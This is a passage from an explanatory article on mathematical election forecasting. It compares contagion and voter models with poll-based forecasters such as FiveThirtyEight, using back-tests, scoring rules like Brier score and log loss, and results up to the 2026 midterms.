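where X is the fraction of a state's population in some group. The index is 1 if the fractions are equal and approaches 0 as they become very different. Branstetter and colleagues calculate it separately for education, for the non-Hispanic Black share of the population and for the Hispanic share. At the start of each run, the computer picks one of the three at random and uses its values as the correlations between states.

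If 30% of people in one state and 36% in another have degrees, the two states' education index is 0.83. If their Black shares are 8% and 12%, that index is 0.67, and if their Hispanic shares are 5% and 25%, that index is 0.2. The two states' random steps are therefore strongly correlated in the third of runs that use the education index, but only weakly correlated in the third that use the Hispanic index. The average correlation over all the runs is about 0.57.

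By accident, Volkening and colleagues also ran the model with the correlations assigned to the wrong states, and the results were similar. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose there are n swing states of equal importance, each with a margin whose standard deviation is s, and that the average correlation between pairs is ρ. The standard deviation of their average margin is

s × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n).

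With 12 swing states and s at 5.9 points, the standard deviation of the average noise is 1.7 points if the noise is independent and 4.7 points if ρ is 0.6. A candidate who needs the average to move 3 points in their favour has a 4% chance in the first case and a 26% chance in the second. The formula uses only the average correlation, so it gives the same result if Ohio's correlations with Pennsylvania and Nevada are swapped.

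The index is also never negative, so any version of it makes the states tend to move together. The share of graduates varies by only about a factor of two between states, so almost every pair has an education index above 0.5. The 2016 result therefore supports using some positive correlation, but it is weak evidence that demographics are the right way to choose it. Giving every pair the same correlation would be a useful comparison. If Trump's chance stayed near 21%, the demographic data would add little to the national forecast, though they could still matter for other questions, such as which states a candidate is likely to win together.

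Transmission links the states even when the noise is independent, because a random Republican gain in Florida helps to win over undecided voters in Ohio. Yet in the experiment, Trump's chance with independent noise was still only about 5%. Correlated errors, which statistical forecasters were already using, raised it to 21%. *The Economist*'s model, as Han and colleagues describe it, has separate correlation tables for movements in opinion and for polling bias, while the contagion model represents both with one source of noise.

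### Why the range need not narrow as the election nears

A lead in November should imply a higher chance of winning than the same lead in July, because there is less time to lose it. In an extreme example from *Mathematical Politics* (2025), a candidate whose polls imply almost certain victory in an election held tomorrow would have only about a 52% chance if the election were a year away.

The date of a forecast affects which polls the modellers use to fit the contagion model's rates, but not when the noise starts. Branstetter and colleagues run every simulation from 1 January to Election Day, so a forecast made in July and one made on the eve of the vote both contain about 308 days of noise.

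An election-eve forecast therefore includes random movements in months that have already passed. By the same calculation, about 15% of runs in the 2020 version would be more than 8 points away from the fitted curve by mid-October. A run might have the Republican 8 points ahead in a state where October's polls show a tie. The modellers don't discard or correct that run, and its final result counts as much as any other.

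Statistical models can also cover the whole year without this problem. *Variance Deltas for Visualizing and Explaining Posterior Uncertainty* (2026) applies the model of Heidemanns and colleagues to the 2016 election, from the first recorded poll to Election Day. The model gives very little probability to paths far from the polls, so the polls constrain the path up to the date of the forecast, and most of the variation is in the days that remain.

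The table shows the difference for a candidate who leads the forecast by 3 points on each date. The first column of probabilities uses the 5.9-point standard deviation from the 2020 version. The second starts the same daily noise from the current polls, as a random walk would. The third also allows for a polling error with an illustrative standard deviation of 4 points.

| Days left | Noise since 1 January | Noise from today | Noise from today, plus polling error |
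|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 70% | 79% | 71% |
| 30 | 70% | 95% | 75% |
| 1 | 70% | Over 99.9% | 77% |

The probabilities in the middle column are overconfident on election eve because they are calculated as if the polls were exactly right. Unlike statistical forecasts, the contagion model has no separate allowance for polling error, so the only allowance is the noise accumulated between January and the forecast date.

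This substitute can work reasonably well on election eve. Volkening and colleagues' 2016 forecasts were for election eve, and they had matched the width to ranges that already allowed for polling error. A July forecast's range has to cover the same polling error plus four more months of campaigning, so a width that is right in November is probably too narrow in July.

The July and November ranges can differ in width because Branstetter and colleagues refit the rates for each forecast date, and different rates can make random gains fade faster or slower. But nothing in the method makes the range shrink as the election approaches. When a candidate's chance of winning rises between summer and autumn, it is mainly because the forecast margin has grown.

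The ranges also leave out uncertainty about the rates. All 10,000 runs use the same fitted values, although the polls don't determine the rates exactly. A Bayesian forecaster would use different plausible rates in different runs. The contagion modellers could get a similar effect by refitting the model to many randomly altered copies of the polls and simulating from each fit. This would widen the summer ranges more than the final ones, because errors in the rates matter most in early forecasts.

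## The contagion model's record against poll-based forecasts

In 2020, Volkening and colleagues wrote that the contagion model performed as well as popular forecasters. This is roughly true for predicting winners, but FiveThirtyEight has usually predicted margins of victory more accurately.

### Four ways to score a forecast

The simplest score is the success rate, the percentage of races in which the forecaster correctly predicted the winner. Neither the success rate nor the margin error accounts for probabilities, so the modellers also use two scores that do.

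The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to one party, and o is 1 if that party won and 0 if it lost. Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the candidate who won. Lower is better for both. A forecaster who gives every candidate a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69.

Suppose a forecaster covers two races:

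| | Race A | Race B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Democrat by 5, 80% chance | Democrat by 1, 60% chance | |
| Result | Democrat by 9 | Republican by 1 | |
| Right winner? | Yes | No | 50% |
| Margin error | 4 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Log loss | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

The forecaster named the wrong winner in race B but came closer to the margin there. Branstetter and colleagues give a more extreme example from Arizona, which Joe Biden won by about 0.3 points in 2020. A forecast of a 20-point Biden win there would have counted as a success, and a forecast of a 0.1-point Donald Trump win as a failure. They therefore consider the margin error more informative than the success rate.

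Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 99% chance and the candidate loses, the Brier score for that race is 0.98, just under the maximum of 1. The log loss is 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

### Back-tests of 2012 and 2016

Volkening and colleagues first tested the model on the elections of 2012 and 2016, using polls up to the eve of each vote. They ran the equations without noise, so these forecasts named winners and margins but gave no probabilities. The published comparison uses success rates, which convert into the following numbers of wrong calls:

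| Election | Races | Contagion model | FiveThirtyEight | Sabato's Crystal Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President, 2012 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| President, 2016 | 51 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Senate, 2012 | 31 | 3 | No comparison | 2 |
| Senate, 2016 | 33 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Governors, 2012 | 9 | 0 | No comparison | 2 |
| Governors, 2016 | 12 | 1 | No comparison | 2 |

Across all 187 races, the contagion model made 14 wrong calls and Sabato's Crystal Ball made 15. In the 135 races where a comparison with FiveThirtyEight is possible, the contagion model made 10 wrong calls and FiveThirtyEight made 8.

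The overall success rates make the forecasts look better than they were. In the 2016 presidential election, the contagion model's success rate was 88.2% and FiveThirtyEight's was 90.2%. But 39 of the 51 contests were in the two superstates, and all of these went the way almost everyone expected. Every wrong call was in the 12 swing states, where the contagion model was right six times and FiveThirtyEight seven. Coin tosses would have been right six times on average.

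A forecaster could have matched the contagion model's accuracy in 2016 without any polls, by predicting that every state would vote as it had in 2012. That rule would have missed the six states that changed parties (Florida, Iowa, Michigan, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin) and scored 88.2%. In 2012, the same rule would have missed only Indiana and North Carolina and scored 96.1%, while the contagion model got all 51 contests right. Over the two elections, the model correctly predicted two more of the 102 contests than the rule would have.

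The success rates also depend on whether skipped races are counted. Volkening and colleagues left out the 2012 governor's races in Delaware and West Virginia because there were no polls. Counting those races as failures lowers the model's success rate for governors that year from 100% to 81.8%. Sabato's Crystal Ball called both correctly, so including them raises its rate from 77.8% to 81.8%. For the 2012 Senate races, counting two skipped states as failures lowers the model's rate from 90.3% to 84.8%, compared with 93.9% for Sabato's Crystal Ball. The model needs polls, but a forecaster who also uses fundamentals can still make a reasonable guess without them.

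### The live forecasts of 2018

The 2018 midterms were the model's first live test. Volkening and colleagues posted forecasts the night before the vote and later scored a corrected rerun, which predicted the same winners as the original forecasts. The table covers the 13 governor's races and 14 Senate races they modelled individually.

| | Governors: margin error | Wrong / not called | Log loss | Senate: margin error | Wrong / not called | Log loss |
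|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contagion model | 4.1 points | 4 / 0 | 0.589 | 4.6 points | 3 / 0 | 0.396 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 3.1 points | 4 / 0 | 0.548 | 3.7 points | 3 / 0 | 0.410 |
| Sabato's Crystal Ball | None given | 3 / 1 | 0.585 | None given | 1 / 0 | 0.379 |
| Cook Political Report | None given | 0 / 12 | 0.670 | None given | 0 / 9 | 0.553 |

The contagion model and FiveThirtyEight picked the wrong winner in the same four governor's races. In Florida, one of the four, the contagion model had the Democrat, Andrew Gillum, ahead by 0.4 points, and the Republican, Ron DeSantis, won by 0.4, so its margin was off by only 0.8 points. On average, though, the contagion model's margin errors were about a point larger than FiveThirtyEight's for both offices.

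The log-loss results are mixed. For governors, the contagion model scored 0.589, equivalent to giving every eventual winner a 55% chance, and FiveThirtyEight scored 0.548, equivalent to 58%. Both did only slightly better than a coin flip. For the Senate, the contagion model narrowly beat FiveThirtyEight, with scores equivalent to 67% and 66%. Over 14 races, that lead would disappear if the contagion model had given just one winner a 49% chance instead of 60%.

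Comparisons with the newsletters are even less exact, because newsletters publish ratings rather than probabilities. Volkening and colleagues had to choose a probability for each rating, and used 50% for "toss-up," 67.5% for "lean," 85% for "likely" and 97.5% for "solid." The Cook Political Report made no wrong calls but has the worst log loss in the table, because it rated most of these races as toss-ups. Different probabilities could change the order of the forecasters.

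The superstates also affect the scores, because the modellers give every state in a superstate the same margin. In their posted forecasts for governors, the Republican superstate's margin was 18.5 points, but the Republican governor of New Hampshire won by about 7 points and the one in Massachusetts by about 33. When Volkening and colleagues scored each state separately, the model's average margin error rose to 5.5 points for governors and 6.5 for the Senate, compared with 3.5 and 4.1 for FiveThirtyEight.

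Scoring every state separately has the opposite effect on log loss. The contagion model then beats FiveThirtyEight for both offices, with a log loss of 0.215 against 0.221 for governors and 0.163 against 0.184 for the Senate. In its simulations, each superstate went to the expected party at least 99% of the time, and log loss rewards near-certainty about safe races. A forecaster can therefore miss the margins in safe states badly and still get an excellent log loss.

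Volkening and colleagues also computed what the model would have forecast for the 2018 Senate races earlier in the year. The average margin error was 6.7 points in August, 5.8 in September and 5.0 in October, and log loss fell from 0.56 to 0.44 over the same months. The success rate didn't change between July and the final forecast because it was too coarse to reflect a two-point improvement in the margins.

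The choice of polls can affect how the model compares with FiveThirtyEight. For 2018, Volkening and colleagues had copied polls by hand from RealClearPolitics. Branstetter and colleagues later repeated the Senate forecasts with polls that FiveThirtyEight had collected. The model then missed two races, Indiana and Missouri, while FiveThirtyEight missed those two and Florida. The model's margin errors were also lower than those of FiveThirtyEight's standard forecast. The equations were the same, so the ranking reversed because of the different polls and some small changes in how the modellers filtered and grouped them. The rerun came years after the election, so the live result is still better evidence of how the model performs before the outcome is known.

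### Presidential, Senate and governor's races, 2004–2022

Branstetter and colleagues extended the test to presidential elections from 2004 to 2020 and to Senate and governor's races from 2012 to 2022. For each election they computed five forecasts, roughly one a month from July to the eve of the vote. The table gives the average margin error in presidential swing states for the October forecast, which uses polls up to 31 days before the election.

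| Election | Average margin error in October | Incumbent running? |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2.2 points | Yes |
| 2008 | 6.4 points | No |
| 2012 | 2.2 points | Yes |
| 2016 | 5.4 points | No |
| 2020 | 4.3 points | Yes |

The errors were smaller when a president was seeking re-election. Branstetter and colleagues connect this with earlier research on the importance of incumbency, and voters' opinions of a sitting president are plausibly more settled. But even if incumbency made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two largest of the five errors fell in the two elections without an incumbent. Michigan and Nevada account for much of the 2008 error.

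Forecasts generally became more accurate as the election approached, for every office and by every measure. Polls also become more accurate during a campaign, so a model fitted to them should improve even if its rule for persuasion adds nothing to its accuracy.

The model did best on presidential races and worst on governor's races. Its final 2020 forecasts predicted the winning party in every governor's race, despite large errors in the predicted margins. Polls of governor's races are fewer and less accurate. FiveThirtyEight stopped forecasting these races in 2020 but resumed in 2022.

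The 2020 presidential election allows the most detailed comparison with FiveThirtyEight, whose forecasts are available for all five dates. FiveThirtyEight's margins in the swing states were about 1.2 points closer to the results than the contagion model's. The two had similar success rates and Brier scores, but both measures include the 36 safe contests.

In the Senate races of 2020 and 2022, the contagion model was less accurate on every score. FiveThirtyEight published three versions of its Senate forecast: one driven by polls, one that added fundamentals, and one that also added expert ratings. The contagion model had larger margin errors than nearly all of them, which suggests that fundamentals explain only part of FiveThirtyEight's advantage. Branstetter and colleagues mention FiveThirtyEight's many adjustments to polls as another likely factor.

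### What the pollster correction changed

Branstetter and colleagues tested that explanation by shifting each poll to offset its pollster's average error in earlier elections. For the 2020 presidential race, the correction lowered the model's average swing-state error by about 1.8 points. Averaged over the five dates, the model's error went from 1.2 points larger than FiveThirtyEight's to 0.64 points smaller.

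This is the model's best result against FiveThirtyEight in a presidential race, but it comes from a back-test, and the gain came from correcting the polls, since the contagion equations were the same with and without the correction. State polls overstated support for Democrats in both 2016 and 2020, so adjusting for past errors was bound to help. FiveThirtyEight could have made the same correction and might have gained as much. Even in 2020, the correction didn't help in every state, and in Nevada it added more than 4 points to the error of the late forecasts.

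The correction made little difference to the forecasts for the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. It improved the Senate forecasts in every election year from 2012 to 2022 except 2014, when it increased the average error by almost 2 points. The forecasts for governors also got about 2 points worse that year.

The correction failed in 2014 because the pollsters' records then covered only 2004, 2008 and 2012, and the polls had leaned Republican in the last two of those elections. The correction therefore moved the forecasts toward the Democrats, just as the polls began to overstate Democratic support. In New Hampshire, the Democratic candidates for senator and governor both won, but by much less than the corrected forecasts implied. The success rate did not reflect this failure either, because the forecasts still had the right winners.

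The contagion equations cannot indicate that the polls' lean is about to reverse, because polls are the model's only information about voters.

### The 2024 election

Branstetter and colleagues published their paper on Election Day 2024, before its forecasts for that year could be scored. They used polls downloaded on 28 October and presented forecasts with and without the pollster correction. The corrected forecasts were more favourable to Trump.

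The success rate is an especially poor guide for that election. The modellers placed 39 of the 51 contests in superstates, and all 39 voted as expected. Trump won all seven main swing states, by margins of about 0.9 points in Wisconsin to 5.5 in Arizona. A forecaster who got all seven wrong and everything else right would still have had a success rate of 86%. Six of the seven margins were below 3.5 points, so moving every forecast by 3 or 4 points could have raised that rate to nearly 100%.

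The pollster correction moved the polls about 2 points toward Republicans, which was the right direction. In an election this close, the decision to apply it could easily matter more to the model's success rate than anything in its equations.

The final forecasts from 538 and Silver Bulletin gave Kamala Harris and Trump almost exactly even chances, and *The Economist* gave Harris 56%. Their Brier scores for the presidency were therefore about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.31. The first two did no better on this single event than a coin flip would have, but that doesn't make them bad forecasts, since the race may really have been even. Abramowitz's regression on fundamentals missed the national margin by about 4 points.

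### The 2026 midterms

Statistical forecasters became more confident of a Democratic win as the 2026 campaign went on. In July, Decision Desk HQ (2026) gave Democrats a 62% chance of winning the House and Republicans a 57% chance of keeping the Senate. In early August, FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026) gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and a 55% chance of winning the Senate. Democrats won both. The table shows the final probabilities and Brier scores from *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), published two days after the vote. Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where people bet on the result.

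| | Democrats win House | Brier score | Democrats win Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

*The Economist* and the forecasting site Split Ticket gave Democrats a 92% to 93% chance of winning the House. VoteHub gave them 89% and Decision Desk HQ 84%. For the Senate, *The Economist* gave the parties about even chances, while Focaldata, the polling company that published *US midterm elections 2026*, gave Democrats 67%.

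Morris's comparison doesn't include the contagion model, whose documented live forecasts run from 2018 to 2024.

With only one result for each chamber, these scores rank forecasters by how confident they were in the Democrats. A forecaster who had said 100% in both cases would have finished first. The same problem affects Morris's comparison over time. FiftyPlusOne's forecasts for control of Congress beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from the start of August, but every day was scored against the same election, so FiftyPlusOne won each one by giving the Democrats a higher probability.

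FiftyPlusOne's August forecast did less well on seat counts. Its median was 230 Democratic House seats, with a range of 211 to 253, and 51 Senate seats, with a range of 47 to 55. When Morris wrote the review, Democrats had won or were on course to win 255 to 260 House seats, and they won 56 in the Senate. Both results were above the forecast ranges. So was the Democratic lead in the national House vote, which was forecast at 7 points, plus or minus 5, and was on track to be about 14. A single national error, underestimating the Democratic vote almost everywhere, was enough to produce all three misses.

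Late forecasts also underestimated the Democrats. According to Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), Morris expected on the morning of the election that Democrats would have 54 senators if the polls erred as they did in 2018 and 2022, and 50 if they erred as they did in recent presidential years. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the Harvard and Caltech team behind ElectIt, a model of congressional races, expected Democrats to receive 54.0% of the two-party vote, a lead of 8 points. That was about 6 points less than the margin that was emerging after the election. The leading forecasters all picked the right winner of the House but were surprised by the size of the win.

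Scores for individual races are more informative than scores for control of Congress, but two reasonable ways of scoring the same election ranked different forecasts first. Morris combined six measures of accuracy and ranked Silver Bulletin first and his own forecast, FiftyPlusOne, second. The *New York Times* then scored the individual races independently and found FiftyPlusOne the most accurate over the whole campaign, according to Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*.

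The *Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), also found that prediction markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the campaign but were more accurate near Election Day, when the polls had become stale. Traders can react to news within minutes, while a forecaster has to wait for new polls. A mechanistic model fitted to monthly poll averages responds even more slowly.

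A comparison of 16 Senate races shows how much a ranking can depend on one result. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, reports an average Brier score of 0.086 for the company's panel and 0.101 for Polymarket. Both scores assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the race was still undecided. The two favoured different candidates only in Iowa, where the panel gave the Democrat, Josh Turek, a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Turek won, and that race accounts for about 40% of the difference in the scores.

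### The missing comparison with a plain poll average

None of these comparisons can show whether the contagion equations improve a forecast, because FiveThirtyEight adjusts its polls, weights them differently and often adds fundamentals. The contagion model could lose because it uses unadjusted polls, even if its theory of persuasion is sound, or win because it had better luck with the polls.

The natural benchmark is a plain average of the polls the modellers already use. Each state's latest 30-day average could serve as the forecast. Neither Volkening and colleagues nor Branstetter and colleagues report a comparison with this benchmark.

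A good test would include two further forecasts. One would extend a straight line through the monthly averages, to check whether any gain comes from following trends, which needs no theory of contagion. The other would use the contagion equations without the links between states. If it did as well as the full model, forecasting would not need the hundreds of transmission rates between states.

Suppose the Democrat's lead in a state averages 1 point in May, 2 in June and 3 in July. A forecast made in early August from the plain average gives a Democratic lead of 3 points. The midpoint of the July average is about 105 days before the vote, so extending the trend in a straight line adds 3.5 points and gives a lead of 6.5. The contagion equations might give a figure between the two, because growth slows as the undecided group shrinks. If the Democrat then wins by 4, the plain average is off by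 1 point and the straight line by 2.5. Repeating this comparison for every state and election since 2004 would show whether the equations correctly predict when a trend will continue and when it will stop.

Even before an election, the modellers could measure how far the contagion forecast is from the plain average of the polls. If the two differ by half a point, their margin errors can't differ by more than half a point, whatever the result. The average difference between the forecasts is therefore an upper limit on how much the equations can reduce the average error. That difference is probably small for election-eve forecasts, which the 2012 and 2016 back-tests and the main 2018 comparison all used.

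The August forecasts are a better test of the model. Its average error for the 2018 Senate races was 6.7 points that month. Comparing this with the error of a plain average of the same polls would show whether the model's equations made the forecast better or worse.

*ElectIt*, by Ebanks, Katz and King, shows how to do this kind of test. It presents one forecast without any polls of the current campaign, a second that adds the national generic ballot, and a third that also adds state and district polls. Comparing the three with the results shows how much each kind of poll contributed. The contagion modellers have done this for the pollster correction, which made a difference of 1.8 points in 2020. They could do it for the contagion itself with polls and code they have already made public.

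### Can anyone rank presidential forecasters?

Even with the right comparison, there may be too few elections to settle the matter. Presidential elections happen every four years, and each one gives a single winner. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (2024), Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood calculated that it would take decades to millennia to establish whether probabilistic presidential forecasts in general are reliable.

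Suppose the favourite wins 70% of presidential elections, and one forecaster always gives the favourite a 70% chance while another always gives 60%. Over many elections, their Brier scores will average 0.21 and 0.22 respectively. In a single election, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 if the favourite wins and worse by 0.13 if the favourite loses. These swings are so much larger than the average difference of 0.01 that it would take about 340 elections, or more than 1,300 years, for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

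Larger differences between forecasters take fewer elections to detect. If favourites win 90% of the time, it takes about nine presidential elections, or 36 years, to distinguish a forecaster who always gives the favourite a 90% chance from one who always says 50%, by the same standard. On the eve of most elections, forecasters disagree by much less than that.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood argue that the 51 separate contests in each election add little evidence, because forecast errors tend to go in the same direction across states. If the errors in 12 swing states have an average correlation of 0.6, they provide about as much information about the average error as 1.6 independent states would. The 2016 presidential comparison, in which the contagion model missed six swing states and FiveThirtyEight five, is therefore very weak evidence that either was better.

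One way to get more data is to include more kinds of election. Ebanks and colleagues pool many forecasts and check whether events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. They cover every House and Senate race and can test the method on results going back to 1946. This provides far more data than presidential elections alone, although a national swing like the one in 2026 still affects hundreds of races at once. Using these races to judge presidential forecasts also assumes that a forecaster who is good at House races will be good at presidential ones. The contagion model's record gives some reason to doubt this, because its accuracy differed a lot between presidential and gubernatorial races.

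Forecasts can also be scored on margins instead of winners, which can reveal a poor forecast much sooner. A forecaster who expected a near tie and one who expected a 6-point win may both have named the right winner, but the actual margin immediately shows who was closer. Margins are less useful for judging a forecast's probabilities, since those depend on how often very large errors occur, and such errors are rare.

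It should also take fewer elections to tell whether the contagion model is more accurate than a plain average of its own polls. When two forecasters use different data, much of the difference between their errors is luck. Forecasts made from the same polls share the same polling error, most of which cancels when they are compared. The number of elections needed rises with the square of the remaining noise, so halving that noise cuts the number by three quarters.

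## Voter models, in which people copy one another

Voter models use a simpler rule for how people change their minds than the contagion model does, and often have two or three adjustable parameters instead of hundreds. Researchers have mostly fitted them to past election results, not to polls.

### Copying one person at a time

In the basic voter model, everyone holds one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of one of their contacts, also chosen at random. Clifford and Sudbury introduced the rule in 1973 to study conflict over territory, and it was only later called the voter model. *Gillespie algorithms for stochastic multiagent dynamics in populations and networks* (2021), a guide to simulation methods, calls it "not a very realistic model of voting."

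Suppose five people all know one another. Ann, Ben and Cal are Democrats, and Dee and Eve are Republicans. The computer picks Ben, who copies Eve and becomes a Republican, so Republicans lead 3 to 2. Next it picks Ann, who copies Cal, but nothing changes because both are Democrats. Then Dee copies Ann, and Democrats lead 3 to 2 again.

From that position, the Democrats lose a supporter at the next step if the computer picks one of the three Democrats and that person copies one of the two Republicans among the other four people. The chance of this is 3/5 × 2/4, or 30%. The chance that the Democrats gain a supporter is 2/5 × 3/4, also 30%. The two chances are equal whatever the split, so support moves at random without favouring either side.

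The share of Democrats can keep changing until everyone agrees, when there is no other opinion left to copy. In a finite connected group, some sequence of copies leading to unanimity is always possible, so the group eventually reaches it. The expected share of Democrats stays at its starting value throughout. If that value is 60%, the group therefore has a 60% chance of ending up entirely Democratic and a 40% chance of ending up entirely Republican.

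If everyone can copy everyone else, a group that starts evenly split takes about 0.69 × n rounds on average to become unanimous, where n is the number of people and each person updates about once per round. With one round a year, that is 69 years for 100 people and about 100 million years for 150 million voters. In an electorate that large, the random copies almost cancel out, and support moves by less than a hundredth of a point in a typical year. A pure copying model of a large, well-mixed electorate therefore predicts that the next result will match the last one.

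### Stubborn voters and noise

If both sides have some voters who never change their minds, neither opinion can disappear. These stubborn voters also determine the long-run average result.

Suppose there are z₁ stubborn Democrats, z₂ stubborn Republicans and F free voters, of whom k are currently Democrats. Democrats gain a supporter when one of the F − k free Republicans copies one of the k + z₁ Democrats. They lose one when one of the k free Democrats copies one of the F − k + z₂ Republicans. The expected change is therefore proportional to

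(F − k)(k + z₁) − k(F − k + z₂) = Fz₁ − k(z₁ + z₂).

The terms for free voters copying one another cancel. The expected change is zero when

k/F = z₁/(z₁ + z₂).

With 10 stubborn Democrats and 8 stubborn Republicans, Democrats make up an average of 10/18, or 55.6%, of the free voters in the long run, and the same share of the whole electorate. The starting split and the number of free voters don't affect this average. If only one side has stubborn voters, everyone else eventually joins it.

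Individual results still vary around the average, and how much they vary depends on the number of stubborn voters. *Voting Contagion* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2016) shows that with one stubborn voter on each side, every possible split of the free voters is equally likely. When there are many on each side, results cluster around the average in a bell curve.

Both opinions can also persist if people sometimes change their minds spontaneously, which physicists call noise. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of such models, notes that a group with little noise can spend most of its time near unanimity and occasionally switch sides. Noise and stubborn voters are mathematically equivalent. Suppose a person copies a contact 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The result is the same if, instead of tossing a coin, the person copies each of two stubborn voters, one on each side, 1% of the time.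 *Asymptotic behaviour of the noisy voter model density process* (2021) uses this equivalence to analyse the noisy model.

### Commuters and the map of county results

In *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?*, Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) tested the noisy voter model on county results from the presidential elections of 1980 to 2012. They found two patterns that stayed the same whoever won.

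A party's share varies between counties in roughly a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 11 points in every election. Neighbouring counties also vote alike, and the similarity fades slowly with distance. The correlation between counties falls with the logarithm of distance, so each doubling of the distance lowers it by about the same amount. If it falls by 0.1 between 50 and 100 miles, it falls by another 0.1 between 100 and 200.

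Fernández-Gracia and colleagues used census data on where people live and work, covering 3,117 counties and about 162,000 commuting links between them, whereas the contagion model assumes uniform mixing. Half the time, a simulated voter copies someone from their home county, and the other half, they copy someone who works in the same county as they do. A commuter can therefore pick up an opinion at work and pass it on at home. The noise represents everything else that affects a vote, including local media and personal judgement.

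They started the simulation from the 2000 results and tried different noise levels. With too little noise, the counties became more and more alike. With too much, the spread kept growing and neighbouring counties no longer resembled each other. They chose a level that kept the standard deviation at 11 points, so the model matches the size of the spread because they tuned it to. They didn't tune it to the geographical pattern, but the simulated correlations still fell with the logarithm of distance. The simulated results also had realistic spreads when added up by congressional district and by state. Without long commutes, the correlations were too weak.

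This is good evidence that the model captures how political similarity is spread across the map, but weaker evidence that people copy their colleagues. Averaged over many voters, the copying rule becomes a diffusion equation, like the one for heat spreading through a metal plate, and diffusion on a surface typically produces logarithmic correlations. Other processes that make nearby places more alike, such as regional news or people moving house, could produce a similar map.

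Fernández-Gracia and colleagues also ran the model from 2000 to 2004 and compared each county's simulated gap from the national average with its real gap. For 80% of counties, the simulated gap was between 0.6 and 1.5 times the real one. For example, if a county was really 10 points more Democratic than the country, the model typically put it 6 to 15 points above. For congressional districts, the range was 0.9 to 1.1. They don't report how accurate it would have been to assume that each county's gap stayed the same as in 2000. That assumption is probably hard to beat, because the political map changes little in four years.

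### Separating social influence from outside influence

Braha and de Aguiar used stubborn voters to measure how much Americans influence one another's votes. In their model, the free voters represent the people of a county, and the stubborn voters represent influences from outside the social network, such as the media, the candidates' qualities and party loyalty. They fitted the model separately for each state and year, using county results from presidential elections from 1920 to 2012.

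Their method relies on how much county results vary. If N voters decide independently, each with a probability μ of voting Democratic, the variance of the county's Democratic share is μ(1 − μ)/N. When people copy one another, their votes are no longer independent and the variance is larger:

variance = μ(1 − μ)/N × (N + z)/(z + 1)

Here z is the total number of stubborn voters. The last factor is the social influence index, the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if voters were independent.

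For example, suppose a state's counties have 10,000 voters each and are 50% Democratic on average. If voters chose independently, the standard deviation of the county results would be half a point. If the actual standard deviation is 10 points, the variance is 400 times as large, so the index is 400. Solving the equation gives a z of about 24. In the model, outside influence is equivalent to only about 24 stubborn voters in a county of 10,000, and nearly all the copying is between ordinary voters.

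The predicted bell curve fitted well, and a statistical test failed to reject it in 95% of state-election combinations. The index rose over the century, and Braha and de Aguiar identify 1984 as the start of a period of high social influence, which they connect with weaker party loyalties. They found the highest values in the Middle Atlantic states and, from 1988, in parts of the West, including California. The lowest values were in the Great Plains.

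The conclusions about social influence depend on the hard-to-defend assumption that outside influences are the same in every county of a state. Suppose that half the counties are rural and vote 40% Democratic, the other half are urban and vote 60% Democratic, and nobody copies anybody. The standard deviation is again 10 points and the index is again about 400. Shalizi and Thomas identified the same difficulty in social networks, where similarity can look like contagion.

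The index also grows with the number of voters. If turnout in the example rose from 10,000 to 50,000 per county and the spread stayed at 10 points, the index would rise from 400 to 2,000, while the estimated number of stubborn voters would remain about 24. Americans cast about 27 million votes for president in 1920 and about 129 million in 2012, in roughly the same number of counties, so growth in the electorate alone would have raised the index almost fivefold. Differences in county size could also explain much of the regional pattern, since counties in New Jersey and California have far more voters than those in Nebraska. A fairer measure of change would be z itself, which depends on the spread and hardly at all on turnout.

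A good fit also does not show that copying produced the results. In *Opinion models, data, and politics* (2024), Gsänger, Hösel and colleagues fitted four models to election results from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. A "reinforcement" model, in which people give more weight to opinions like their own, fitted best. *Competing opinions and stubbornness* (2014) describes another model, which was tuned to Poland's 2005 election and matched the distribution of votes in several other countries with the same settings.

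### Why these patterns don't identify a winner

These models reproduce the spread of county results and the correlation between neighbouring counties. Both patterns describe how counties differ from the national average, but not the average itself. If every county had voted 3 points more Democratic in 2004, neither pattern would have changed, but John Kerry would have won the popular vote.

Fernández-Gracia and colleagues say their model isn't meant to predict the winning party. They mapped the differences between a 12-year simulation and the 2012 results twice, first raw and then with the national average removed from both, and the second map showed close agreement. Copying and noise don't favour either party in their model, so its expected national result is the one it started with. For 2004 that means another narrow Democratic lead in the popular vote, but George W. Bush won it by about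 2.4 points.

Braha and de Aguiar's model includes an average for each state, z₁/(z₁ + z₂), but they estimate it from the same election the model describes. To forecast with it, they would need to know the balance of outside influences before the vote.

### A forecast from past results

Vendeville, Guedj and Zhou (2020), in *Forecasting elections results via the voter model with stubborn nodes*, came closest to a real forecast. They estimated the numbers of stubborn voters from earlier results and ran the model forward to the next election, without polls. They applied the method to British general elections and to the national popular vote in American presidential elections since 1912.

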